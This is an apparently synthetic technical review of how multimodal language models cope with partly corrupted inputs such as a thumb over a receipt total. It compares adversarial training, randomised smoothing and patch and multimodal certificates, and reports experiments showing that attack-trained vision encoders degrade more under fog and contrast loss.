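# Resilience of Multimodal Language Models to Partly Corrupted Inputs: What Defences Against Attacks Leave Open

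## What partial corruption is and why it is a separate problem

A multimodal language model takes images, audio or video as well as text, and answers in text. Each kind of input is a modality. People use these models to query documents, interpret charts and describe photographs, and they often supply flawed inputs, such as a blurred photo, a recording with gaps or a question full of typing errors. Partial corruption is damage to some of the inputs, or to part of one input, while the rest stays intact. A resilient model either answers correctly from what is left or abstains, meaning it declines to answer or says that the input does not allow an answer.

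Most defences for these models address a narrower danger, adversarial perturbations. These are changes to an input, usually too small for people to notice, that an attacker has optimised to make a particular model fail. A defence against them may or may not help a model read a torn page.

Suppose someone photographs a restaurant receipt and asks a model for the total. A thumb may cover the figure, glare may wash out a corner, or the typed question may contain errors. The app that stores the photo may have attached a caption that describes a different receipt. A person would cope with all of these problems without much thought, mostly by looking at the picture again, and would say so if the thumb made the question impossible to answer.

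### From photograph to answer

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a vision-language model into a vision encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two. The encoder runs first, cutting the photograph into a grid of small squares, or patches, and turning the pixel values of each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. Layers of self-attention then update every patch's vector using the vectors of the other patches. A vector that at first represented only a few dark strokes on white paper then also includes some information about the rest of the image, such as that the strokes are at the bottom of a column of prices.

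A projection layer then converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the LLaVA model, did this with a single trainable matrix on top of CLIP, a widely used vision encoder. According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), the encoder in the later LLaVA-1.5 produces 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and the projection layer expands each vector to 5,120 numbers, the length of a word vector in that language model. The language model processes these vectors and those for the question as one sequence. It writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the image, the question and the answer so far.

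This is still the usual design; *Hawkeye* (2026), on models for illegible text, calls it the standard recipe. But *From Pixels to Words* (2026) describes two models, Fuyu and EVE, that feed image patches straight into the language model with no separate encoder. A defence that hardens the vision encoder cannot be applied to such models.

According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages them down to 256 vectors, each representing a square 56 pixels on a side. A thumb that covers an area 170 pixels wide and 110 high therefore hides about six of these squares. That is a little over 2% of the image as the language model receives it, but it includes the total. Because self-attention runs before the averaging, the thumb also slightly changes the other 250 vectors.

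No step in this standard pipeline marks damage. The encoder produces a vector for skin just as it does for digits, and the language model still has to generate an output. When the image doesn't determine the answer, the model can fall back on its language prior, meaning what it would answer from the text and its training alone. *Context-Independent OCR with Multimodal LLMs* (2025) points out that models may correctly fill in unclear characters from context, but that context doesn't help with a random string of digits. A restaurant total is nearly as unpredictable, unless it can be worked out from the rest of the receipt. The user cannot tell whether the model read the total or guessed it.

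Models seldom indicate that an answer is a guess. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (Zhou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,600 impossible tasks involving images that contain text. In some, the crucial text was blurred until illegible, masked or cropped out; in others, the user's text contradicted the image. Without an instruction to check, OpenAI's GPT-5 (since superseded) recognised 15.38% of the tasks as impossible, and the best model, Claude-4.5-Sonnet, recognised 50.06%. An instruction to check first raised GPT-5's score to 84.44%, so it could detect most of the impossible tasks but usually did not do so unprompted. However, the same instruction also made many models refuse more tasks that were possible. These percentages are only a rough guide to how models handle covered text, because they pool eight kinds of trap and were scored by a language model, which agreed with human labels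 on about 86% of a checked sample.

### Four kinds of damage

Writers on the subject use "robustness" for several different things. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, already complained that "robustness" had come to mean robustness to attack, and they wrote down the difference. Let f be an image classifier, x an image and y its correct label. Adversarial robustness is

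min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

or the accuracy that survives the worst small change δ. Here b is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make; later work mostly writes it as epsilon. Corruption robustness is

average over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

where C is a set of common corruptions, that is, damage that arises without an attacker, such as blur, noise, fog or compression. The average weights each corruption by roughly how often it occurs in the world.

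On the receipt, an attacker with a budget of 4/255 may move each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255, which nobody would see. The attacker uses knowledge of the model to choose these changes so that a total of 36 comes out as 86. Blur from a shaky hand changes many of the same values by far more, but it isn't chosen to cause an error. Accuracy under attack is a minimum over tiny changes, while accuracy under blur is an average over changes that may be large, so neither bounds the other.

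Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C to measure the average case, and most synthetic corruption tests derive from it. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a standard object-recognition dataset, and applied 15 algorithmic corruptions from four families (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts) at five levels of severity, producing 75 corrupted versions of each image. For each corruption, they added up a network's errors over the five severities and divided the total by that of AlexNet, an older network, so that hard corruptions would not outweigh easy ones. The final score is the mean of the 15 ratios. They asked researchers not to train on the test corruptions, since a model's score on corruptions it has trained on is little evidence of how it handles others.

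The same paper contains an early hint that the two kinds of robustness are related. Other researchers had already broken adversarial logit pairing, a defence against attacks, but it still made a classifier's answer flip 41% less often under everyday changes such as mild blur and noise, on a small version of the companion benchmark, ImageNet-P. However, this was one defence on one image classifier, and it was tested only on mild changes to the whole image.

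Research on multimodal models inherited the division. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) describes corruption tests and adversarial tests as distinct lines of work, and Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, call their study of natural damage complementary to adversarial studies. Their benchmark builds on ImageNet-C and adds three kinds of mask that hide part of the picture, much as the thumb does. It damages only the images and leaves the text unchanged, so it does not cover the misspelt question or the wrong caption.

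Partial corruption of one input, such as the thumb or the glare, does not fit either formula well. The thumb changes the pixels it covers by far more than 4/255 and leaves the rest alone, so it lies outside the attacker's usual budget. One could add "thumb" to the set C and average over positions, but the average would hide what the thumb covers, which is what matters. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) makes this distinction for scientific figures by blurring two kinds of text. A capable model can recover some text from its surroundings, such as a legend label that matches a coloured line. Other text cannot be recovered, and a truthful model should say so. On a receipt where the dish prices and the tax are legible, the model can add them to find a covered total. If a thumb of the same size also covers the price of the only dish, the model cannot work out the total.

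Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) argue in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* that damage to text in an image can turn one symbol into another, as well as making the picture vaguer, and that later reasoning steps amplify the error. If glare makes a 3 in a price look like an 8, any total that the model computes from that price will be wrong, even if its arithmetic is correct.

When a photograph of one receipt comes with the caption for another, only one of the model's inputs is corrupted. Every vector from the photograph may be perfect, and the trouble starts when the model combines them with the text. *Intention-Aware Semantic Agent Communications for AI Glasses* (2026) gives a real example of one channel failing while another works. The subtotal on a receipt was 36000. A text-recognition program working from a low-resolution photo returned garbled text that included both 38000 and 36000, and a model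 that received only this text answered 38000. Given the image itself, the model answered correctly. The garbled text also contained the string "SQoQO" and, in what looks like the line for change, the figure 14000. A person who suspects that "SQoQO" was originally 50000 can subtract 14000 to get 36000. The test ran the two channels separately, so it doesn't show how the model would have answered with both.

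Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave 13 models a text passage together with an image of a passage that contradicted it. The models' preference between the two was essentially arbitrary and varied with the order of the inputs, the model and the dataset. The images were of rendered text, so the result may not carry over to photographs of receipts, but a preference that depends on input order is a poor basis for trusting either input.

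A damaged input is also different from a missing one. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress this difference in *Modality Fault Lines* and propose measuring it as accuracy with the input removed minus accuracy with the input present but damaged. A positive result means that the damaged input does more harm than no input. For example, a caption containing somebody else's total would do more harm than a blank caption field. *Diverse via bounded Agreement* (2026) reports such a case in a system that combines several sensors, where partly corrupted signals from RFID tags could do more harm than no RFID signals at all.

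Corruption is called "adversarial" or "common" according to how it comes about, and "partial" according to where it falls, so both attacks and accidents can be partial. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, a survey of threats and defences, that an attacker on a multimodal system no longer needs to control every input, because compromising some of the modalities can be enough. An adversarially altered photo submitted with an honest question is both an adversarial perturbation and a partial corruption, because only one of the inputs is bad. An attacker doesn't need optimisation either. Someone padding an expense claim can deliberately put a thumb over the total when photographing a receipt, producing the same pixels as if the thumb had slipped there.

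### The open problem

Li and colleagues list resilience to partial corruption first among the future directions in section 5.1 of their survey. They argue that more modalities give an attacker more ways in, but also that some information is present in more than one modality, so one can stand in for another. Models should therefore not over-rely on any subset of their modalities, and defences should exploit this cross-modal redundancy through selective modality rejection, confidence-aware fusion or adaptive weighting.

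The survey does not define these three terms. In the plain sense of the words, a system with selective rejection would discard the caption if it did not match the photograph. Confidence-aware fusion would combine the two according to the system's confidence in each, and adaptive weighting would shift influence between them case by case. All three need some signal of which input is bad, which is hard to get because, as Li and colleagues write, defences "can no longer presume which modality is compromised". A fixed rule to trust the photo over the caption works when the user's app has attached the wrong text, but fails when the caption is right and the photo has glare across the digits.

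Section 5.1 is a one-paragraph proposal with no experiment, so evidence for or against it has to come from trials by others. There is some reason to expect that weighting inputs at answer time will not be enough. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) finds that when a model trained on text and images has to work without the image, its drop in performance is associated with dependencies between modalities that formed during training, as well as with the missing information. If so, over-reliance depends partly on how developers train the model.

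The proposal also treats the whole modality as its unit, but the thumb covers only part of the photograph. A system that rejected the photograph because of six bad vectors would throw away the dishes, the prices and the tax, which are the only remaining way to work out the total. A defence that relies on redundancy also needs another source of the same information, but the typed question doesn't say what the meal cost, and often there is no caption. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) gives a rough idea of when a model should abstain. It replaced one, two or all three of a model's inputs with material about something else. Human annotators judged abstention the right response in about 98% of cases with all three replaced, but in at most 4% when one sound input remained. Abstention is likewise the only correct response when a receipt's total and prices are both hidden and there is no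 other source for them, but section 5.1 does not mention it.

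## What defences against attacks guarantee, in mathematical terms

The two standard defences against adversarial perturbations, adversarial training and randomised smoothing, both start with a fixed set of changes that an attacker may make to the input. Any guarantee they offer covers every change in that set, even if a cheap sensor caused it by accident, but no change outside it. Whether they guarantee anything about a receipt partly covered by a thumb therefore depends first on the size of the damage, as each defence measures it.

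### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the training program keeps altering the inputs so as to raise the model's error, and trains the model on the altered versions. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write down the objective for a model that answers in text. Take an image x, a prompt p and the correct answer y, which is a sequence of T tokens. For a model with parameters θ, the loss on this example is

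L(θ; x, p, y) = − Σ log P_θ(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, x, p), summed over t = 1, …, T

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next correct token, given the image, the prompt and the correct tokens so far. The sum is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole answer. It is about 0.1 if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, and 4.6 if it gives 1%. Adversarial training looks for

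min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, p, y) ]

Here δ is a change to the image, ‖δ‖∞ is the largest amount by which it moves any single colour value, and ε is the perturbation budget, the limit on that amount. The inner maximisation finds the change within this budget that makes the correct answer least likely. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to make this worst-case loss small on average over the training examples, where E denotes the average.

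Suppose adversarial training brought the worst loss within the budget on one image below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The correct answer would then have a probability above one half under every permitted change. Because that probability is a product of token probabilities, each of those would also be above one half, and a model that always writes its most probable token would produce exactly the correct answer. But checking that the worst loss is this low is impractical for a large model. Training programs search for the worst δ with a limited number of steps and may miss it, and the average is over training images rather than the user's photograph. Adversarial training therefore doesn't prove that the model will answer correctly, even within the budget.

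The inner maximisation changes only the image. The prompt p stays fixed, so the objective does not prepare the model for a misspelt question or somebody else's caption. The target y also stays fixed, which makes sense when nobody can see the changes. But if a developer also permitted changes such as a thumb covering part of the image, the same formula would reward the model for stating a total hidden by the thumb, when it should abstain.

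Most earlier defences of this kind trained the vision encoder alone and then swapped it into an existing model, keeping its output close to CLIP's so that the language model could still use it. Malik and colleagues think this constraint limits robustness, and they trained the LLaVA model end to end with the min-max objective. This made the model worse on both clean and attacked images when it used an ordinary CLIP encoder, but raised accuracy on visual questions under attack by 4.3% when the encoder had already undergone large-scale adversarial training on images and text. The formula doesn't determine how such robust encoders handle blur or noise, so this has to be tested by experiment.

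### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does come with a proof, but the proof is about a modified model. Take an image classifier f. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, record the label that f gives, repeat this many times with fresh noise, and return the most frequent label. Let pA be the probability of that label and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that no change to the image with an L2 size below

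R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the label that wins the vote. The L2 size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all colour values. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. R is the certified radius.

The noisy copies of an image form a cloud of points around it, and altering the image shifts the cloud. The proof uses the overlap between the old and new clouds. If the shift is small compared with σ, they mostly coincide, so the vote can't change much, however erratic f is. In the worst case, a shift of size r lowers the leader's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The two become equal at r = R.

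Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, extend the method to models that write free text. Treating each distinct sentence as a label would be useless, because "36.00" and "The total is 36" would split the vote. They therefore have a second language model, which they call an oracle, group the answers that mean the same. The oracle may make mistakes. If there are only two possible meanings, and the oracle confuses them at a rate e below one half, then the true share p of the leading answer follows from the share q that the oracle reports:

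p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

With q = 0.9 and e = 0.05, p is 0.94. Whenever q is above one half, p is at least as large as q, so a user can safely put q into the radius formula without knowing e.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. The standard analysis requires 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies of each input. Seferis and colleagues found that 100 copies gave about half the average radius that 10,000 would give. Processing 100 copies took 2.8 seconds on four A100 graphics processors, compared with 38 seconds for 1,000. If the leading answer doesn't reliably win more than half of the votes, the procedure abstains. Their main experiments added noise only to the image and tested only whether a reply was harmful or harmless, so the extension to open-ended answers is mostly theoretical so far.

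A certificate of this kind guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a certified answer can be wrong. If the smoothed model reads 86 in 99% of the noisy copies of a receipt that shows 36, the answer 86 is certified. A model that always answered 20, whatever the picture, would have the largest possible radius. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the answer is both correct and provably stable.

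### The size of a grey patch

Ordinary partial damage lies far outside both budgets. For example, suppose a square of 32 by 32 pixels is greyed out in a colour image of 336 by 336 pixels, changing each colour value in the square by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The square contains 1,024 of the image's 112,896 pixels, or 0.9%.

An adversarial budget of 4/255 allows each value to change by up to 0.0157. The grey square changes the values it covers by about 32 times as much, but leaves the other 99.1% of the image unchanged.

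With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, randomised smoothing gives a certified radius of 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. The square changes 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 colour values by 0.5 each, so its L2 size is 0.5 × √3,072, or about 27.7, which is about 24 times the radius. The radius is large enough to cover greying one pixel in this way, but not two. If the change is spread evenly over the whole image, the radius allows each value to move by only about half a step out of 255.

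More noise would enlarge the radius, but reaching 27.7 would take so much that no picture would be legible. Even if all of 10,000 noisy copies gave the same answer, the radius guaranteed at 99.9% confidence would be about 3.2σ. A radius of 27.7 would therefore need a σ of about 8.7, more than eight times the difference between black and white.

A model may still read the greyed image correctly. If the square falls on a blank margin, almost any model will still read the receipt. The radius is a lower bound on what the smoothed model can withstand, and the theorem guarantees neither success nor failure beyond it.

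### Certificates for patches

Other guarantees limit where the damage falls instead of how strong it is. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, describe the damaged image as

x′ = r ⊙ z + (1 − r) ⊙ x

where r is 1 inside some rectangle and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and z can be anything at all. The defender has to know the size of the rectangle but not its position or its contents. A grey square, a thumb, a spot of glare and an attacker's printed sticker all fit this description if they stay within the rectangle.

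PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, covers parts of the image with masks arranged so that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides it completely. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem behind it: if a classifier gives the correct label y on the clean image under every pair of masks, the defence returns y for every patched version of that image.

The defence first applies each mask alone. If no mask changes the prediction, it returns that prediction, which must be y, because one of the masks hid the patch and left an image identical to the masked clean one. If a mask changes the prediction, the defence adds each second mask to it in turn and accepts the new label only if all the results agree with it. The mask that hides the patch passes this test, since every second mask then gives y. A wrong label can't pass, because one of the second masks hides the patch and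 gives y instead.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) gives PatchCleanser's results on ImageNet for a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. Accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, and certified accuracy was 62.1%.

The number of mask pairs to check depends on the size of the masks. Lyu and colleagues show that a mask of width M hides a patch of width w only when the centre of the patch lies in the middle M − w pixels of the mask. A row of length L therefore needs at least L/(M − w) masks, rounded up. For the 32-pixel square in the 336-pixel image, masks 64 pixels wide need 11 positions along each side, or 121 in all, giving 7,260 pairs. Masks 144 pixels wide need only 9 positions in all, giving 36 pairs, but each mask hides 18% of the image, and the classifier must still classify the image correctly with two of them in place.

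Lyu and colleagues propose replacing the pairs of masks with a single round of masks that hides every possible patch k times. They report certified accuracy of 75.5%, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. When predictions disagree, their rule returns a label that appears exactly k times. The geometry ensures that k masks hide the patch, but it does not obviously stop an attacker from getting a wrong label from k of the others. The higher figure is best treated as a claim until someone independently confirms the rule.

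These certificates also have a practical gap. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends patch defences to classifiers that give an image several labels, defines such a defence as an inference procedure and a certification procedure. The certification procedure needs the true label and is used only for evaluation. It can establish that 62.1% of a set of clean test images are safe from any patch, but a user with a single photograph, perhaps already damaged, cannot run it because they don't have the true label.

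Zhou and colleagues prove that the model's own prediction can't replace the true label in certifying an image if a patch has changed that prediction and the image was certifiable when clean. Some mask hides the patch and restores the original label, so the masked predictions no longer all agree with the unmasked one, as a certificate requires. Their defence, MRCert, avoids this problem by testing up to four masks at once. If an image contains one patch, some first mask should hide it, and the resulting answer should then stay the same under any three further masks. When that happens, MRCert returns the answer with a certificate.

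MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the 224-by-224-pixel images whose label had been changed by an attack with a 16-pixel patch, and for 24.8% with a 32-pixel patch. PatchCURE, a masking defence from 2024, certified none of them. In exchange, MRCert had lower certified accuracy on clean images, 39.5% against PatchCURE's 53.4% for the larger patch. Certifying the whole ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or between two and three seconds per image.

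The guarantee assumes that the model was right about the clean image and that the input has at most one patch, which fits in a square of known size. When the image of the receipt is scaled down to 224 pixels, the thumb is about 43 by 28 pixels and would need a 43-pixel square, larger than any that Zhou and colleagues tested. Two thumbs would break the assumption that there is at most one patch.

All of these defences return labels. The masking argument requires only a way to decide whether two answers agree, so grouping answers by meaning, as Seferis and colleagues do, might extend it to free text. But a single grouping error could then invalidate the proof, and none of this work includes such an extension.

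The theorem's condition is also much harder to meet for reading the total on a receipt than for recognising a dog. A dog is usually still recognisable with two parts of the picture hidden. On the receipt, some pair of masks hides the total, and the model can then be right only if it works the total out from the prices or guesses it. The patch may also contain anything, including a different total in the same print. A certified defence must return the same answer whatever the patch contains, so its answer can't depend on the printed total. Patch certificates are therefore possible only where other parts of the image also give the answer, and a certified system has to rely on those parts.

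### Certificates for several modalities at once

A patch certificate doesn't cover the question or the caption. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) was the first to certify a model against damage to all of its inputs together. It treats each modality i as a collection of n_i basic elements, such as pixels or audio frames, and assumes an attacker can change up to r_i of them in any way. The defence repeatedly draws a random sample of k_i elements from each modality, runs the model on only those elements to get a label, and takes a vote over the labels.

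The guarantee depends on how often a sample misses the damage entirely. That probability is

ρ = product over i of C(n_i − r_i, k_i) / C(n_i, k_i)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. Apart from small rounding terms, the theorem for changed elements reduces to a simple condition: the label can't change if

pA − pB ≥ 2(1 − ρ)

where pA is now a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote and pB an upper bound on the runner-up's. Nobody needs to know which modality is bad, since the condition covers damage to all of them within their budgets. That partly answers the difficulty that Li and colleagues raise.

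Wang and colleagues tested this on emotion recognition from video clips with 108 image frames and 79,380 audio frames. Each sample kept 5 image frames and 1,000 audio frames. With 8 frames changed in each modality, ρ is about 0.61 and the required lead is 0.78. They certified correct answers for more than 40% of the clips, while an older method that sampled from both modalities as one pool certified none. With 10 frames changed in each modality, the required lead rises to 0.93. Even a unanimous vote of the 100 samples they drew supports a lower bound of only about 0.91 for eight emotions, and certified accuracy fell to zero.

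Deleted frames were easier to cope with, and certified accuracy stayed above 60% with 10 frames deleted from each modality. That is because the theorem requires a lead of only 1 − ρ for deletions, half the lead it requires for changed frames. A changed frame can move votes from the correct label to a wrong one, whereas a missing frame can't add votes to any label. This is a formal counterpart of the previous section's observation that a damaged input can do more harm than a missing one.

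The certificate is very weak for damage in one place. Since a lead can't exceed 1, ρ has to be at least one half. If the elements are pixels and the damage is the 32-pixel grey square, the defence can keep at most 76 of the image's 112,896 pixels in each sample, and no model can read a receipt from 76 scattered pixels. The limit is this low because the theorem covers 1,024 changed pixels anywhere in the image and doesn't use the fact that they are adjacent. The certificate is weaker still for a caption from another receipt. If every element of the caption may be wrong, every sample that includes any of it is suspect, ρ is zero, and the only remedy within this scheme is to ignore the caption.

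The budgets in MMCert count elements, which suits missing frames better than faint noise. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify robustness against an attacker who changes some text tokens and also alters the image by a bounded L2 amount. They prove that separate certificates for the image and the text do not combine into a joint one. A change to the image and a change to the text can each stay within their own certified limits and still change the answer together, because the worst case depends on the sum of their effects. Their theorem computes this joint worst case directly.

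They applied it to a model that judges whether an image with text is safe, using memes in which the picture and the words were each harmless alone but unsafe together. With one token added at the end of the text, the average certified image radius was 3.76, compared with 3.99 when only the image could change. These radii can't be compared with the 1.16 above, because the filter declares an input unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe, rather than more than half. If exactly half of an input's noisy copies looked unsafe, its radius would be zero under a majority vote but about 1.95 under this rule with σ = 0.5. Such a rule may suit a safety filter that should err towards flagging, but not a question about a restaurant bill.

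When the attacker could replace any token, as a typing error does, the joint certificate covered an average of only 0.33 tokens. Certifying each input took about 500 seconds on an H100 graphics processor, with 10,000 noisy copies. The method certifies a decision that an input is safe or unsafe, not a written answer. It still certified more than MMCert-style subsampling, which certified none of these memes because discarding parts of the picture and the words destroyed the combination that made them unsafe.

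### What no defence can recover

Suppose two receipts are identical except that one has a total of 36 and the other 86, and nothing else on either determines the total. If a thumb covers the total in both photographs, the photographs are identical, pixel for pixel. Any procedure then treats them the same way, whatever its training and however many masks or noisy copies it uses. If it answers 36, it is wrong about the second receipt, and if it chooses at random, its probabilities of being right on the two receipts add up to at most 1.

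Information theory puts the general case as an inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, X̃ the damaged input, and h any processing that uses only X̃ and what the system learned beforehand. Then

I(Y; h(X̃)) ≤ I(Y; X̃)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing can make the remaining information easier to use, but it can't add any about this particular receipt. A program that paints digits over the thumb takes them from its knowledge of other receipts.

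The highest accuracy any system can reach on a damaged input x̃ is the probability of the most likely answer, max over y of P(Y = y | x̃). If only the damaged part held the answer, the system can only guess from the prior, meaning what the undamaged parts and general knowledge suggest. When the missing answer is the total on a café bill, that guess may be quite good if nearly everyone orders the same set lunch. If the total could equally be any of 5,000 amounts, the guess will be right once in 5,000 times. The system can instead abstain, which is better when a wrong total would harm the user more than no total.

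The limit applies only when the undamaged inputs don't determine the answer. When they do determine it, a wrong answer means the model didn't use information available in its inputs, and a better defence could correct that.

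## Experiments that test attack-trained models on ordinary damage

In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment on how ordinary damage affects attack-trained multimodal models. They fitted the LLaVA model with different vision encoders and had each version caption damaged photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. They damaged the photographs with the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at five levels of severity.

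### Four encoders in fog

The first encoder was ordinary CLIP. Two others, FARE and Sim-CLIP, are copies of CLIP that their developers briefly trained against attacks, using the images of ImageNet. FARE's training looks for

min over φ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ]

where φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder, which stays fixed, and φ is the copy in training. The inner step finds the small change δ that pushes the copy's output furthest from what the original produces for the clean image. The outer step pulls the output back. This needs no labels or captions, and FARE's developers ran it for only two passes through the data. The resulting encoder can go straight into an existing LLaVA. Sim-CLIP is similar, but its training compares the directions of the vectors for the clean and the perturbed image. Malik and colleagues used the versions trained with a budget of 4/255, here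 called FARE-4 and Sim-CLIP-4.

The fourth encoder has about a billion parameters, compared with CLIP's 304 million. Its developers trained it to resist attacks, first on a web-scale collection of images and text and then on ImageNet. Malik and colleagues trained the rest of LLaVA with this encoder so that the language model could adapt to its output, and called the result Robust-LLaVA-G.

All three attack-trained encoders help against attacks. Malik and colleagues scored captions with CIDEr, which measures overlap with human-written captions. On clean images, LLaVA with ordinary CLIP scored 126.5. Under an attack with a budget of 4/255, it scored 3.6, compared with 35.1 for FARE-4, 34.6 for Sim-CLIP-4 and 76.6 for Robust-LLaVA-G.

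The models ranked differently under ordinary damage. The table shows the percentage drop in each model's caption score from the mildest to the most severe level of a corruption. The last row is a simple average over all 15 corruptions.

| Corruption | CLIP | FARE-4 | Sim-CLIP-4 | Robust-LLaVA-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14.5 | 84.3 | 82.0 | 56.7 |
| Contrast loss | 31.2 | 94.0 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
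| Snow | 13.6 | 50.2 | 47.7 | 25.4 |
| Frost | 17.9 | 57.6 | 52.5 | 30.9 |
| Defocus blur | 26.6 | 61.4 | 59.7 | 45.9 |
| Glass blur | 58.9 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 48.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 33.6 | 32.6 | 31.2 | 25.4 |
| JPEG compression | 10.7 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.9 | 55.7 | 49.1 | 27.9 |
| Average of all 15 | 24.3 | 51.6 | 49.0 | 34.2 |

FARE-4's and Sim-CLIP-4's scores each fell further than CLIP's under 13 of the 15 corruptions. Both models therefore made LLaVA much more sensitive to most kinds of ordinary damage, while protecting it from attacks. Robust-LLaVA-G's score fell further than CLIP's under ten corruptions but less under the other five, which include Gaussian noise and JPEG compression.

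Malik and colleagues repeated the test on two sets of questions about images, VQAv2 and OKVQA, and found similar but smaller differences. On VQAv2, accuracy fell by an average of 12.7% with CLIP, 18.3% with FARE-4 and 14.3% with Robust-LLaVA-G. Accuracy fell less than caption scores, probably because a model can guess many answers from the question alone. Severe contrast loss lowered Robust-LLaVA-G's caption score by 96% but its VQAv2 accuracy by only 39%.

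Robust-LLaVA-G held up better than CLIP on all three datasets under JPEG compression, glass blur (which swaps neighbouring pixels) and elastic distortion (which stretches parts of the image out of shape). Of the 15 types of damage, elastic distortion is the closest to a crumpled receipt. Robust-LLaVA-G's advantage was less consistent under noise. On OKVQA, its accuracy fell less than CLIP's under only one of the three kinds of noise.

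Small differences in these figures mean little. Robust-LLaVA-H, a related model with a somewhat smaller encoder, did slightly better on VQAv2 under the heaviest JPEG compression than under the mildest, presumably by chance. The differences for fog and contrast are far too large to be explained by chance.

### What the percentages hide

The percentages are (S₁ − S₅)/S₁, where S₁ is the score at severity 1 and S₅ the score at severity 5. They leave out any damage already done at severity 1, so a model that lost half its score at severity 1 and little more by severity 5 would look resilient. The damage at severity 1 can be considerable. In the standard ImageNet-C settings, Gaussian noise at that level has a standard deviation of 0.08, or about 20 steps out of 255, which is five times the budget the encoders trained on.

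The percentages also don't show which model scores highest. Malik and colleagues write that CLIP performs best under every corruption, although its score falls by a larger percentage than Robust-LLaVA-G's under five of them. Both can be true because CLIP starts from a higher score. If damage at severity 1 lowered neither model's score, the drops would start from the clean scores, 126.5 for CLIP and 110.4 for Robust-LLaVA-G. CLIP would then score 113 under the heaviest JPEG compression, and Robust-LLaVA-G 108. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, they would score 84 and 80. Robust-LLaVA-G would score higher only under glass blur, by 57 to 52.

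These estimates are rough, since damage at severity 1 already lowers scores and may lower one model's more than another's. But they show that a smaller fall doesn't necessarily mean a better caption. Someone choosing a model for damaged photographs needs the scores themselves, but Malik and colleagues published only the relative falls for this test.

### Why contrast loss is so harmful

Under contrast loss, all three attack-trained encoders lost about 95% of their caption score, while CLIP lost 31%. This may be because contrast loss shrinks the differences between pixels towards the size of the perturbation budget. ImageNet-C reduces contrast by moving every colour value towards the image's average. The standard settings keep 40% of the original contrast at severity 1 and 5% at severity 5. At severity 5, an edge between pure black and pure white shrinks from 255 steps to about 13.

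An attacker with a budget of 4/255 can brighten the dark side of an edge by 4 steps and darken the bright side by 4, which erases any edge of up to 8 steps. Adversarial training therefore teaches an encoder not to rely on edges that faint. At severity 5, every edge of less than about 160 steps in the original becomes that faint, which probably includes most edges in an ordinary photograph. CLIP can still use these faint edges because it had no adversarial training.

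The experiment did not test this explanation. If it is right, it would account for why the billion-parameter encoder did no better than the two small ones under contrast loss, since all three trained with the same budget. Attack-trained encoders would probably also struggle with a receipt whose print has faded or whose digits lie under glare.

An older explanation concerns spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from low frequencies, which vary slowly across the picture, to high frequencies, which carry fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin and colleagues compared ordinary image classifiers with ones trained on Gaussian noise or adversarial perturbations. Both kinds of training made classifiers more robust to corruptions concentrated in high frequencies, including noise and many kinds of blur, but less robust to fog and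 contrast loss, which mainly affect low frequencies. Such training may teach a classifier to ignore fine detail, where much of the perturbation lies, and so to depend more on the broad patterns that fog disturbs.

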